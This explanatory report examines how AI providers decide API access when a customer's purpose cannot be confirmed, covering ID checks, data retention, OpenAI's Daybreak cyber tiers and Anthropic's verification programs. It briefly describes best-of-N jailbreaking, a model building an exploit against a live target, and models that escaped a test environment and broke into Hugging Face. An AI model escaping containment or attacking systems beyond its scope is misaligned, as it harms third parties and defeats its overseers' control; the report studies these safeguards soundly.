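# Should AI companies refuse frontier model access when a customer's purpose cannot be confirmed?

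## What a provider can and cannot confirm about an API customer

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive the answers. The model stays on computers run by the provider or by a cloud company that hosts it, and the customer pays by use. Anyone from a lone programmer to a large bank may sign up, and often the provider has never heard of them. The provider can usually learn something about who they are, but it is much harder to confirm in advance what they will do with the model's output. Every provider therefore needs a policy for customers whose purpose remains unknown.

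OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a program for vetted security users, gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer who maintains a payment system might send this request to find and patch flaws in it. A thief who has copied the system's source code might send the same words with the same files attached. A good answer to either would list the flaws and where to find them. The only evidence that the customer owns the code is their own use of the word "my".

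Asking a customer for more text does not help much. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a parallel from biology. Vaccine researchers need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize, and so would someone who wanted to alter a virus to escape the immune system. Safety filters try to infer the context from the conversation, but a user can invent that context, or break a plainly harmful project into ordinary questions so that no single request looks wrong. Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation, such as an ID check or a professional certificate, which is harder to fake. These kinds of evidence confirm different things, however, and the term "verified user" does not distinguish between them.

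### Identity, affiliation, authorization and end use

Identity is who the customer is. Affiliation is the customer's employer or institution, and ownership is who owns and controls a customer that is a company. Authorization is permission for a particular act, such as testing a network that belongs to someone else. End use is what the customer does with the output. Banks already distinguish most of these, and a passport establishes only identity. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarizes the international standard, Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, as requiring banks to verify a client's identity, identify the beneficial owners, and understand the purpose of the relationship.

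Identity is the cheapest thing to check about a customer. Before granting access, a provider can ask for a government ID and a payment method. Established checking services cost under $2 per user, according to Wybitul, who expects such checks mainly to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. They cannot establish who will be using the account next month. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes misuse by people who had stolen the credentials of legitimate business customers. Such misuse is hard to notice without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

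Before granting access, a provider can check a customer's affiliation and ownership using company registers, institutional email addresses and, in biology, certificates for handling dangerous pathogens. These records can go out of date, and colleagues share logins. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a benchmark of biological requests that models should refuse or answer, and discusses giving researchers different levels of access. It lists obstacles including credential sharing, spoofing and "the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity". Once customers have access, their accounts' behavior may provide further evidence, for instance when several supposedly unrelated customers send coordinated requests.

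Authorization depends on a third party. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows security testing on systems the user owns or operates, with the system owner's authorization, or within an authorized bug bounty program (a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws). A consultant hired to test a hospital's network could show a signed contract in advance, but only the hospital can confirm that it agreed. The contract also covers only that hospital for that period, so a check at sign-up cannot cover the consultant's next client. Evidence of unauthorized testing may come later, from a log of requests aimed at machines outside the contract or a complaint from the hospital.

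No document can prove an end use before it happens. At sign-up, the provider has only the customer's own statement and whatever it can infer from the other three facts. Once the customer starts work, there may be logs, and these can be good evidence, because someone who asks for a fix after each flaw looks different from someone who asks for working attack code and then for ways to hide it. But the logs don't show what happens after the output leaves the API, since the patch or the break-in happens on computers the provider never sees. A real employee of a real security firm, with a signed contract, can still sell the list of flaws. An end use is unverifiable if the provider has no reliable way to confirm it before granting access, and a great many are unverifiable at sign-up.

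### How a stranger gets access

An ordinary customer registers an account, accepts the provider's terms, adds a payment method and creates an API key. The key is a secret string that the customer's software sends with every request, and the provider treats whoever holds it as the customer. Usage limits cap an account's requests and spending, and providers commonly raise them as the account builds a payment history. Low limits slow new customers down but do not help the provider learn their purpose.

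*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that companies can apply while a model is in use, found some form of identity and request tracing at all four vendors it examined, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS. It describes the mechanism as authenticated account identity, "not full regulatory KYC". KYC, or know-your-customer, is the banking practice of confirming a customer's identity, and sometimes ownership and business, before serving them. Request tracing lets an investigator tie a suspicious request to an account, but it does less to establish who is behind the account.

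Most of what a provider learns later comes from its logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Google keeps Gemini API logs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On its separate cloud platform, Google logs prompts to its ordinary models only after an automated classifier flags something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging.

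Many customers use a model through a cloud platform and never deal with its developer. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI host Anthropic's Claude models themselves, and under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally cannot access what these customers send or receive. Under an older set of terms for Bedrock, Anthropic did receive the volume of use and a notice if someone submitted harmful content. For "Covered Models", Anthropic's label for its most capable models, however, it may retain and review inputs and outputs on any platform. To use Claude Fable 5 through Google's cloud, for example, a customer must agree to share that data with Anthropic.

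Other customers build products such as tutoring apps or coding assistants. Each sends its users' requests through its own account, so thousands of people may look like one customer to the provider. Anthropic applies its usage policy to these end users as well, but only the app's maker might know who they are.

Resale goes further, because the reseller passes on the model itself with no product around it. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required any "model-access intermediary" to get OpenAI's prior review and approval, but an app that only uses OpenAI's models for its own features needs neither. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid resale without express approval, and its usage policy also bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Unofficial sellers still exist. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*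 (2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models, in which 45.83% of checks on the model's identity failed. That figure measures how often the evidence contradicted the seller's label, not how many buyers use such services to hide. When a shadow API does pass requests on to the real model, the developer sees the reseller's account and not the buyer.

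### What zero data retention hides

Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. Businesses that handle medical, legal or financial records often need this. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for it, either for a whole organization or for a single project, and makes them responsible for their users' compliance.

Automated filters still run when nothing is stored, but they have so far judged each interaction alone. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A month of logs would show that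 these requests, each merely odd on its own, belong to a single campaign.

Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of retention for its Covered Models in June 2026, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed a compromise in which the customer can hold the stored data while the provider's automated systems analyze it. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's version sends alerts to the customer's own security team, and Anthropic's staff need not review anything. Alerting the customer works well if someone has stolen a bank's API key, but less well if the customer is the one misusing the model, although Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with no retention for internal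 business applications.

### Default deny and default allow

A provider that cannot confirm a customer's purpose can either deny access until something shows that the purpose is legitimate (default deny) or allow access until there is evidence of misuse (default allow).

Until October 2022, developers had to submit their applications to OpenAI for review and wait for approval, according to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies. That month, OpenAI began letting developers proceed once they had submitted them. In November 2022, it stopped requiring registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring.

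A provider can also set access rules for individual models. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public but gives Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI requires organizations to pass an ID check to use some of its models.

A provider can also make this choice for a single capability. Customers without special approval get standard safeguards, which are refusals, filters and monitoring. A trusted access program gives approved customers models or settings that others cannot have, such as reduced refusals, where the provider blocks their sensitive requests less often. OpenAI has offered GPT-5.5 both ways, with standard safeguards for general work and more precise ones for verified defenders. Wybitul would extend default deny to some material that models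 currently provide to everyone, but only within sensitive categories. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. No one had tested the scheme when Wybitul proposed it.

Finally, a provider can restrict access by country. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) permit access only from an "available region", and Anthropic forbids customers to provide access in breach of its list of supported regions. Country rules are blunter than the others because a good purpose does not by itself qualify a customer in an unavailable region.

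Default deny usually applies to particular models rather than to everything a company offers. A programmer in a supported region can open an Anthropic account and use Fable the same day without anyone confirming their purpose, but still need approval for Mythos.

### What customers must promise about purpose

None of the three companies' usage policies requires an ordinary customer to declare a purpose before starting. They mainly list prohibited uses, and the customer accepts these prohibitions along with the rest of the terms.

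OpenAI's list of prohibited uses, in force since November 20, 2026, includes weapons development, malicious cyber activity, unsolicited safety testing and the use of outputs to train substitutes for its models. The company writes, "We assume the very best of our users," but it requires review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work. When OpenAI considers exempting a partner from a rule, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. This does check the stated purpose, but it applies to few customers.

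Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Its security clause allows customers to search a system for flaws only with the owner's permission, but the policy does not tell ordinary users to submit proof of that permission. People whose work triggers the real-time filters can apply to a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. For everyone else, Anthropic relies on detection and monitoring, and it may warn a customer it suspects or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate that customer's access.

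Google comes closest to requiring a general promise. Its Gemini API terms, in force since March 23, 2026, reserve the service for developers building "for professional or business purposes", a condition that both the engineer and a thief with a registered company would meet. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans uses by the harm they cause and allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, but sets out no way for a customer to prove that one applies. Google may review applications that loosen the safety settings. Otherwise, it tends to ask about purpose only after a customer's use appears to break the rules, when it may send an email to "understand your use case".

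### False denial and false admission

Either default will sometimes produce the wrong result. A provider makes a false denial when it refuses a customer whose purpose is legitimate, such as the engineer who wanted to patch the payment system, and a false admission when it accepts a customer who intends misuse, such as the thief with the copied code. Both terms apply at whichever level the provider made its decision. For example, an engineer who has an open account but cannot get reduced refusals has been falsely denied that one capability.

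The two errors also differ in how easily the provider can discover them. A false admission may show up in the logs or when a victim complains. The provider has no logs for a customer it turned away, and it may never learn that the purpose was good unless the customer appeals. Some harm results from neither error. If a criminal steals a hospital's API key, the provider was right to admit the hospital, and checking the hospital's purpose more thoroughly would not have stopped the theft.

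## OpenAI's organization verification: open accounts, with some models behind an ID check

OpenAI began asking some API customers for ID in April 2025, about two and a half years after it stopped making developers register their applications. Customers who passed became Verified Organizations, which gave them access to OpenAI's newest models and some extra features. OpenAI calls a customer's account on its API platform an "organization", even when the customer is a programmer working alone.

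OpenAI said that "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It wanted to reduce unsafe use while still offering advanced models to everyone else. It did not say what those developers had done or respond when a reporter asked which threats it had in mind, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*.

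OpenAI probably had some recent cases in mind. It had announced that it would remove accounts of users from China and North Korea whom it suspected of using its models for surveillance and influence operations. In January, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API. The research firm Forrester expected the ID check to block developers based in hostile countries and to tie each developer to a single client organization (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*).

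### Which models and features need it

The check first covered o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released that month. What an unverified account could use depended on its usage tier, a level from 1 to 5 that rose with spending. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, unverified accounts in tiers 1 to 3 could not use either model. Those in tiers 4 and 5 could use both, but they could not get summaries of the models' hidden reasoning or stream o3's answers, which means receiving the text as the model writes it. A customer could reach tier 5 just by spending $1,000, according to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, so customers could get basic access to o3 by either showing ID or spending enough, and OpenAI would not learn their purpose from either.

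OpenAI released its image generator gpt-image-1 in the API the same month and required verification for it "to reduce abuse", according to *New GPT Image Model in the API*. Customers who declined verification could still use OpenAI's older DALL-E image models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* says verified organizations also got access to reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, in which a customer trains the model further by grading its answers on the customer's own tasks.

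OpenAI applied an odder restriction to GPT-5 later in 2025, letting unverified customers use the model but not stream its answers. Posters in a GPT-5 thread on OpenAI's developer forum saw no point in this, since the same answer arrives either way. One possible reason is that a provider can scan a finished answer before releasing any of it, but a customer who streams can read the first part before a filter has checked the rest. This is a guess, and it would not explain why checking a customer's ID makes the risk acceptable.

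The restriction on reasoning summaries is easier to understand, because someone who wants to train a competing model on OpenAI's outputs (distillation) would want the reasoning as well as the answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's guide for developers still warned that customers might need to verify before getting summaries from its latest reasoning models, "to ensure safe deployment". The same guide describes other safeguards that OpenAI says are meant to prevent distillation. For example, the API drops saved reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to a different organization or a less capable model. OpenAI probably restricts the summaries for the same reason, although the guide does not say so.

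OpenAI's newer image models may also require verification, according to its *Image generation* guide from September 2026. But the check does not depend only on how capable a model is. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month as its most capable model, and the *GPT-6 Astra* page lists streaming as a standard feature, sets usage limits by tier and mentions no ID check, though OpenAI may still ask a particular account for one. The models it trained specially for security and biology, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, need separate approval, and organization verification alone does not unlock them.

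### The current procedure

A customer starts verification from a prompt in their account or a notice from OpenAI. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check, and OpenAI may ask for one or both, depending on the product. Advertisers, for instance, currently need only the business check.

For the business check, the customer gives the organization's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and its contact information. The customer also describes the organization's "activities or intended use of OpenAI". OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorized to do so. It may compare the submission with business registration or tax records, examine the documents and run compliance or risk screening. It then approves the submission, declines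 it or asks for more information.

Most of this shows that a company exists and, if OpenAI asks for the evidence, that the applicant is authorized to act for it. It is weaker evidence of who controls the company, because OpenAI does not list the owners among the information to prepare, though its risk screening might look into them. The intended use is only the customer's own claim, which a tax office's registration records cannot confirm.

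The statement could still be useful later. If a firm said it was building a tutoring app and then spent a month asking for malware, OpenAI could point to the contradiction and might notice the problem sooner. Someone would have to compare the logs with the form, however, and OpenAI's instructions do not mention such a comparison.

For the identity check, the customer needs an original, physical, government-issued ID from a supported country or territory and a device that can photograph it. OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residence permits and some other documents. It rejects expired documents, scans, photocopies, screenshots, mobile driver's licenses and digital ID cards. It may also ask for a selfie.

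When the check began in 2025, OpenAI sent customers to Persona, an identity-verification company that already screened OpenAI's new users against sanctions lists. A poster in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* quoted a description of a typical Persona selfie check. The user photographs an ID, and Persona compares the details with official databases and anything else the user has supplied. The user then takes a selfie, and Persona checks that it shows a live person who matches the ID photo.

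Requiring a physical document makes it harder to pass the check with a purchased scan of a stranger's passport. Someone could still borrow a real document, but the selfie makes that harder to use. If OpenAI does not ask for a selfie, an applicant could presumably pass with a photo of a cousin's driver's license.

Passing the check shows, with decent reliability, that a particular person is behind the account. OpenAI does not list a statement of purpose among the check's requirements, so a developer who faces only this check may never have to say what they will use the model for.

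OpenAI has also tightened the limit on reusing an ID. In 2025, each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. Now an individual can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI warns that trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. This inconveniences freelancers who set up accounts for several clients, because someone at each client will need to show their own ID.

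### What happens when a customer fails

A customer who fails verification keeps their existing access, so the refusal is fairly mild. A customer refused by mistake usually goes without a model or a feature but doesn't lose the whole account.

Correcting a mistake is harder. OpenAI says that its staff cannot manually override a result and that it will not provide further details about a specific decision. It lists common reasons for failure, including a blurry photo, a name that does not match, an unsupported document, an ineligible organization and a technical fault. A customer can fix a blurry photo by taking another, but that won't help if the organization is ineligible, and the customer may not know which problem they have. Some versions of the process let customers retry or appeal.

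A reasonable argument for keeping the details secret is that a forger who learned exactly why a fake passport failed could make a better one. But secrecy also leaves honest customers guessing, and it deprives OpenAI of corrections that would show how often its check is wrong. OpenAI could tell people that their photo was blurry without helping forgers much.

Separately, OpenAI occasionally asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services at all. According to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, it allows no exceptions to these requests.

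OpenAI uses default allow for ordinary accounts and something close to default deny for the models and features behind the ID check. It withholds these models from people it cannot identify, but customers who pass the check get access even though their purposes may be just as unknown, because a passport doesn't show whether a purpose is legitimate.

Google and Anthropic ask less of ordinary customers at signup, mainly that they be in a supported region and accept the terms, although Anthropic asks some flagged accounts for ID. Several posters in the GPT-5 thread said they would use Google or Anthropic to avoid OpenAI's check. Dishonest customers could do the same, at least until the other company catches them.

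### What the check deters and what it misses

The check should be most useful against people who need many accounts. Someone distilling a model wants a huge number of answers, and spreading the requests over hundreds of accounts makes the pattern harder to see. If each account requires a different person's ID, they need 500 people to open 500 accounts. They could pay people to lend their names and faces, but that costs money, and any of those people might reveal the scheme.

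Verification should also make bans harder to evade. Without an ID check, a banned customer can return with a new email address and another card. If each person can verify only once, that customer has to find somebody else to pass the check. They could still open an unverified account, though, and use every model that OpenAI offers without the check.

OpenAI seems to have closed off at least one intermediary as a way around the check. A user of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reported in the GPT-5 thread that selecting the model prompted them for their own OpenAI key, and that adding the key led to the usual ID check.

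The check does much less against a real person with a hidden purpose. Suppose the thief with the copied payment code has a valid passport, needs only one account and is willing to take a selfie. The check might deter the thief, since OpenAI would have a name to give the police. Otherwise, the thief would pass as easily as the engineer who maintains the system.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" in IT Brew's article and warned that criminals can hijack the credentials of someone who has already passed. Litan also pointed out that OpenAI verifies organizations and not each of their users, so one employee may show a passport for a company where hundreds of people use the models. Litan recommended watching for abnormal behavior after access, which an ID check cannot replace.

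Sean McHale, a partner at the consultancy West Monroe, was more positive in the same article and compared the check to the know-your-customer rules for cryptocurrency. The comparison is fair for identity, but banks are also supposed to understand the purpose of the relationship, which OpenAI's check doesn't cover.

Some legitimate customers never attempt the ID check. In OpenAI's forum, many developers refused to send photos of their face and ID to an outside company, and some complained that they had bought API credits before learning of the requirement. These cases are in effect false denials too, although the customers made the choice themselves. Annoyed customers are more likely to post in a forum thread, so it cannot show how common such refusals are. At least one developer there defended the check as sensible friction.

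It is unclear how much misuse the check has prevented. OpenAI did not say how large the "small minority" was when it introduced the check, and its current instructions don't compare misuse before and after, or between verified and unverified customers. The check plausibly deters people with many accounts, but neither source measures that effect. It would help to know how many of the customers OpenAI has banned since April 2025 had already shown it a valid ID.

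## OpenAI's Daybreak program: fewer refusals for vetted security users

A customer who has shown OpenAI a passport can still expect a refusal when asking for a working attack on software. To get fewer refusals, the customer has to apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity. Daybreak goes further than organization verification because OpenAI also considers what applicants plan to do and restricts how they use their access.

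### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI started the program in February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's best model for security work at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, could work on its own for hours or days. OpenAI used automated monitors to detect suspicious activity, and acknowledged that its safeguards might also affect honest developers and security professionals. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to reduce the interference, and a limited set of organizations got more permissive models.

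In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also examine compiled software for flaws or malware without the source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the program was growing to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". That describes an expansion under way, and OpenAI gave no membership total in its main announcements in May and August. Two days after *Trusted access*, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, nearly all of them big financial firms or technology and security companies.

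OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how a model's answer depends on the customer's access. In one, the user asked for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a publicly known flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner to find vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. In the next prompt, the user asked to run the exploit on a live target, identified only by its web address. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and broke into a test service.

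Nothing in that last prompt showed that the user was allowed to attack the target. OpenAI relied on what it already knew about the account.

The two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August 10. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around the model that screen security requests, but the model would still refuse some requests because OpenAI had trained it to. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

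OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a very large difference between the tiers in how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. These requests were much more aggressive than most defensive work, so Blue may still help a good deal with malware analysis or code review, but only Red approval made a large difference for requests resembling an attack.

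OpenAI then became more cautious. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause legitimate users more friction than it ultimately wanted. It planned to open Astra's advanced security uses to a small group of testers first, then to Blue users. Blue users are still waiting, and OpenAI says it is working on their access.

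GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5 for a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI officials told reporters that it came with stricter identity and account security requirements and more monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

### Who can get what

The table follows OpenAI's current rules. It leaves out GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI is retiring and offers only to customers who already have it.

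| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses and governments | Businesses and other enterprise organizations; individuals cannot apply |
| Main uses | Secure coding, code review and patching | Sorting and confirming flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Authorized attacks on a system to test it, controlled vulnerability research |
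| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in Red-approved organizations | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
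| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a further approval |

A freelancer who hunts for software flaws can therefore get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, no matter how good their record is. A few individuals have Red as an exception, but people cannot apply for one. The freelancer can still use GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards, so OpenAI applies default deny only to reduced refusals on that model and default allow to the model itself. It applies default deny to the Cyber models as a whole.

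Approved customers still have to enable Daybreak. In a company, an administrator has to do this for particular people or projects, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, usually have to turn it on before making a request. This seems sensible even for customers OpenAI trusts completely, since most of their work doesn't need a more permissive model.

### What OpenAI reviews

OpenAI lists four main factors it considers when deciding whether to grant access: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It may ask about an organization's security capabilities and planned defensive work. Buying from OpenAI or signing a contract with it does not guarantee access.

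Persona, which also handled OpenAI's organization verification, checks individuals' government IDs. OpenAI also looks at other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

A business fills in a form, which an administrator must approve and submit. Persona then emails the company's contact, asking them to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether the company gets Blue, Red or both. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* warns companies not to assume that approval for Blue includes Red.

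Identity is the easiest of the four factors to confirm. The applicant's ability to help other defenders is harder to measure, but OpenAI can look for a public record of maintaining widely used software or reporting serious flaws. That record is also useful evidence of purpose because most criminals don't have a long history of such work, though someone who does could still sell the next flaw they find.

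However, this factor favors people who are already established. A student teaching themselves security at home may have a good purpose but no record. The factor also fits poorly with OpenAI's April promise of "clear, objective criteria" and its statement that it did not think it should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". An ID check is fairly objective, but judging how much an applicant would strengthen cybersecurity means making the kind of decision OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

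OpenAI still has only the applicant's account of the intended use, though it can consider whether that account is plausible. A bank's request to test its own payment system is more plausible than a request from a week-old company with no employees.

### Controls after approval

Many of OpenAI's controls apply after approval and would make sense whatever the customer's purpose, so OpenAI seems to accept that it can't confirm a purpose in advance.

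Individuals must protect their accounts with a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing members from September 1 to October 1. Members who turn off the stronger account security, or have no qualifying key left on their account, can lose their approval. Companies must use single sign-on, where employees log in through the company's own system, wherever they use Red.

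These rules guard against someone stealing an approved user's password, but not against an approved user who means harm or shares their access with someone else.

Companies that use Daybreak through the API must enable it for specific projects, which they should keep for internal work. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from IP addresses on an approved list, so a request made with a stolen API key from any other address should fail. An employee in the office could still misuse the model, but OpenAI would know which company and project the requests came from.

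Approved customers may not resell Daybreak, pass other people's requests through it or build it into products for their own customers. Without this rule, one approved company could give access to thousands of people OpenAI had never reviewed.

The rule also creates a problem for security consultants, who test other people's systems. Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but under the onboarding guide, "internal-only" excludes "externally offered security services". A small firm that tests hospital networks therefore seems to need OpenAI's separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists members such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and NCC Group. Partners can use the models in client work but don't share access with clients. A hospital that can afford a partner can therefore benefit from Red without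 applying.

The partner program also comes closer than the rest of Daybreak to checking authorization. Partners agree on the boundaries of each job with the organization they are protecting, so the network's owner helps decide what the model may access. OpenAI still depends on the partner to do this honestly.

OpenAI continues to monitor members after approving them, and Daybreak does not include zero data retention. In the fall, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers were angry because they feared they would be training their own competition. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Monitoring is probably OpenAI's best evidence of a member's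 purpose after approval, so the company could not easily give it up. But it is asking people it has just vetted to accept more monitoring, and they often work with confidential code.

OpenAI has also tried to limit what its models do. Over the summer, some of them escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This should help when an honest customer's agent accesses somebody else's server by mistake, which checking the customer's purpose could not prevent. It helps less with a dishonest customer, who can tell the model that the victim's network is in scope.

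Together, the controls make Daybreak hard to steal, share or use anonymously, which rules out many of the easiest kinds of misuse. A patient attacker with a real job at an approved company could still get access. In its main announcements of the program, OpenAI reports the flaws that its models have found, including more than 400 in one operating system's kernel. It doesn't report how many applicants it turned away or how many approved users it caught misusing the models, and those figures would be much better evidence of whether the vetting works.

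### Approved users who lost access

In 2026, OpenAI withdrew Blue from some individuals it had already approved. OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process." It called this its own error and apologized. It told the affected users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

OpenAI doesn't say what went wrong or how many accounts the problem affected. A bug may have let people through without a proper check, in which case OpenAI was right to check them again. The bug may instead have wrongly removed people who had passed.

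In August, a user wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that their access to Blue had disappeared without notice after more than a month of use (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, 2026). Support told the user to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible. Support said it could not restore the old result or change the new one. Two other users reported similar trouble. Three posts are too few to show how often this happened, and nobody on the forum could confirm that these users were honest defenders.

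If they were, these were false denials, which hurt more than ordinary refusals because the users had already arranged their work around the model and had no idea what to fix. OpenAI's rule against overriding decisions makes sense when a stranger calls support with a sympathetic story, but less so when OpenAI has admitted it was at fault. It could have had a person review these cases, or at least told each user whether the original approval had been a mistake.

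### Anthropic's programs and the gates for biology

Anthropic also handles adjusted safeguards separately from access to restricted models. Its Cyber Verification Program serves roughly the same purpose as Blue, while only approved partners can use its Mythos models. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* mentions that Anthropic made an early Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, available through Project Glasswing.

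The companies differ in what they hold back. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, so only Fable's extra safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities. Someone who bypassed all of them would, in principle, have much of what the partners have. OpenAI also relies on safeguards for Astra, but it trains separate Cyber models as well. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Jailbreaking Astra would not give an attacker the benefit of that additional training, so holding back a whole model is the stronger form of default deny. It also hurts wrongly denied customers more, because they can't get the better model by rephrasing their requests.

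Both companies have similar gates for biology: Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Rosalind. Some of Daybreak's controls, such as hardware keys for protecting accounts, would carry over easily. Others would not, because a security tester can name the machines they have permission to attack and the owner can confirm it, while a vaccine researcher who asks how a virus evades antibodies has no such owner to confirm their permission. The nearest equivalent is probably the researcher's institution, which can confirm that the person works there and that the lab may handle the pathogen, but doesn't see what the researcher does with an answer.

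Mistakes in biology may also be harder to undo. If an approved security user leaks a software flaw, the developer can often patch it within days, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen that is already spreading. This is a reason to require more evidence before granting access in biology, even though the evidence is no better at proving purpose.

### Whether stronger models need stricter gates

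The best case for Red's stricter rules comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder simulations. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke into the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was offering to Blue users in August, never broke in.

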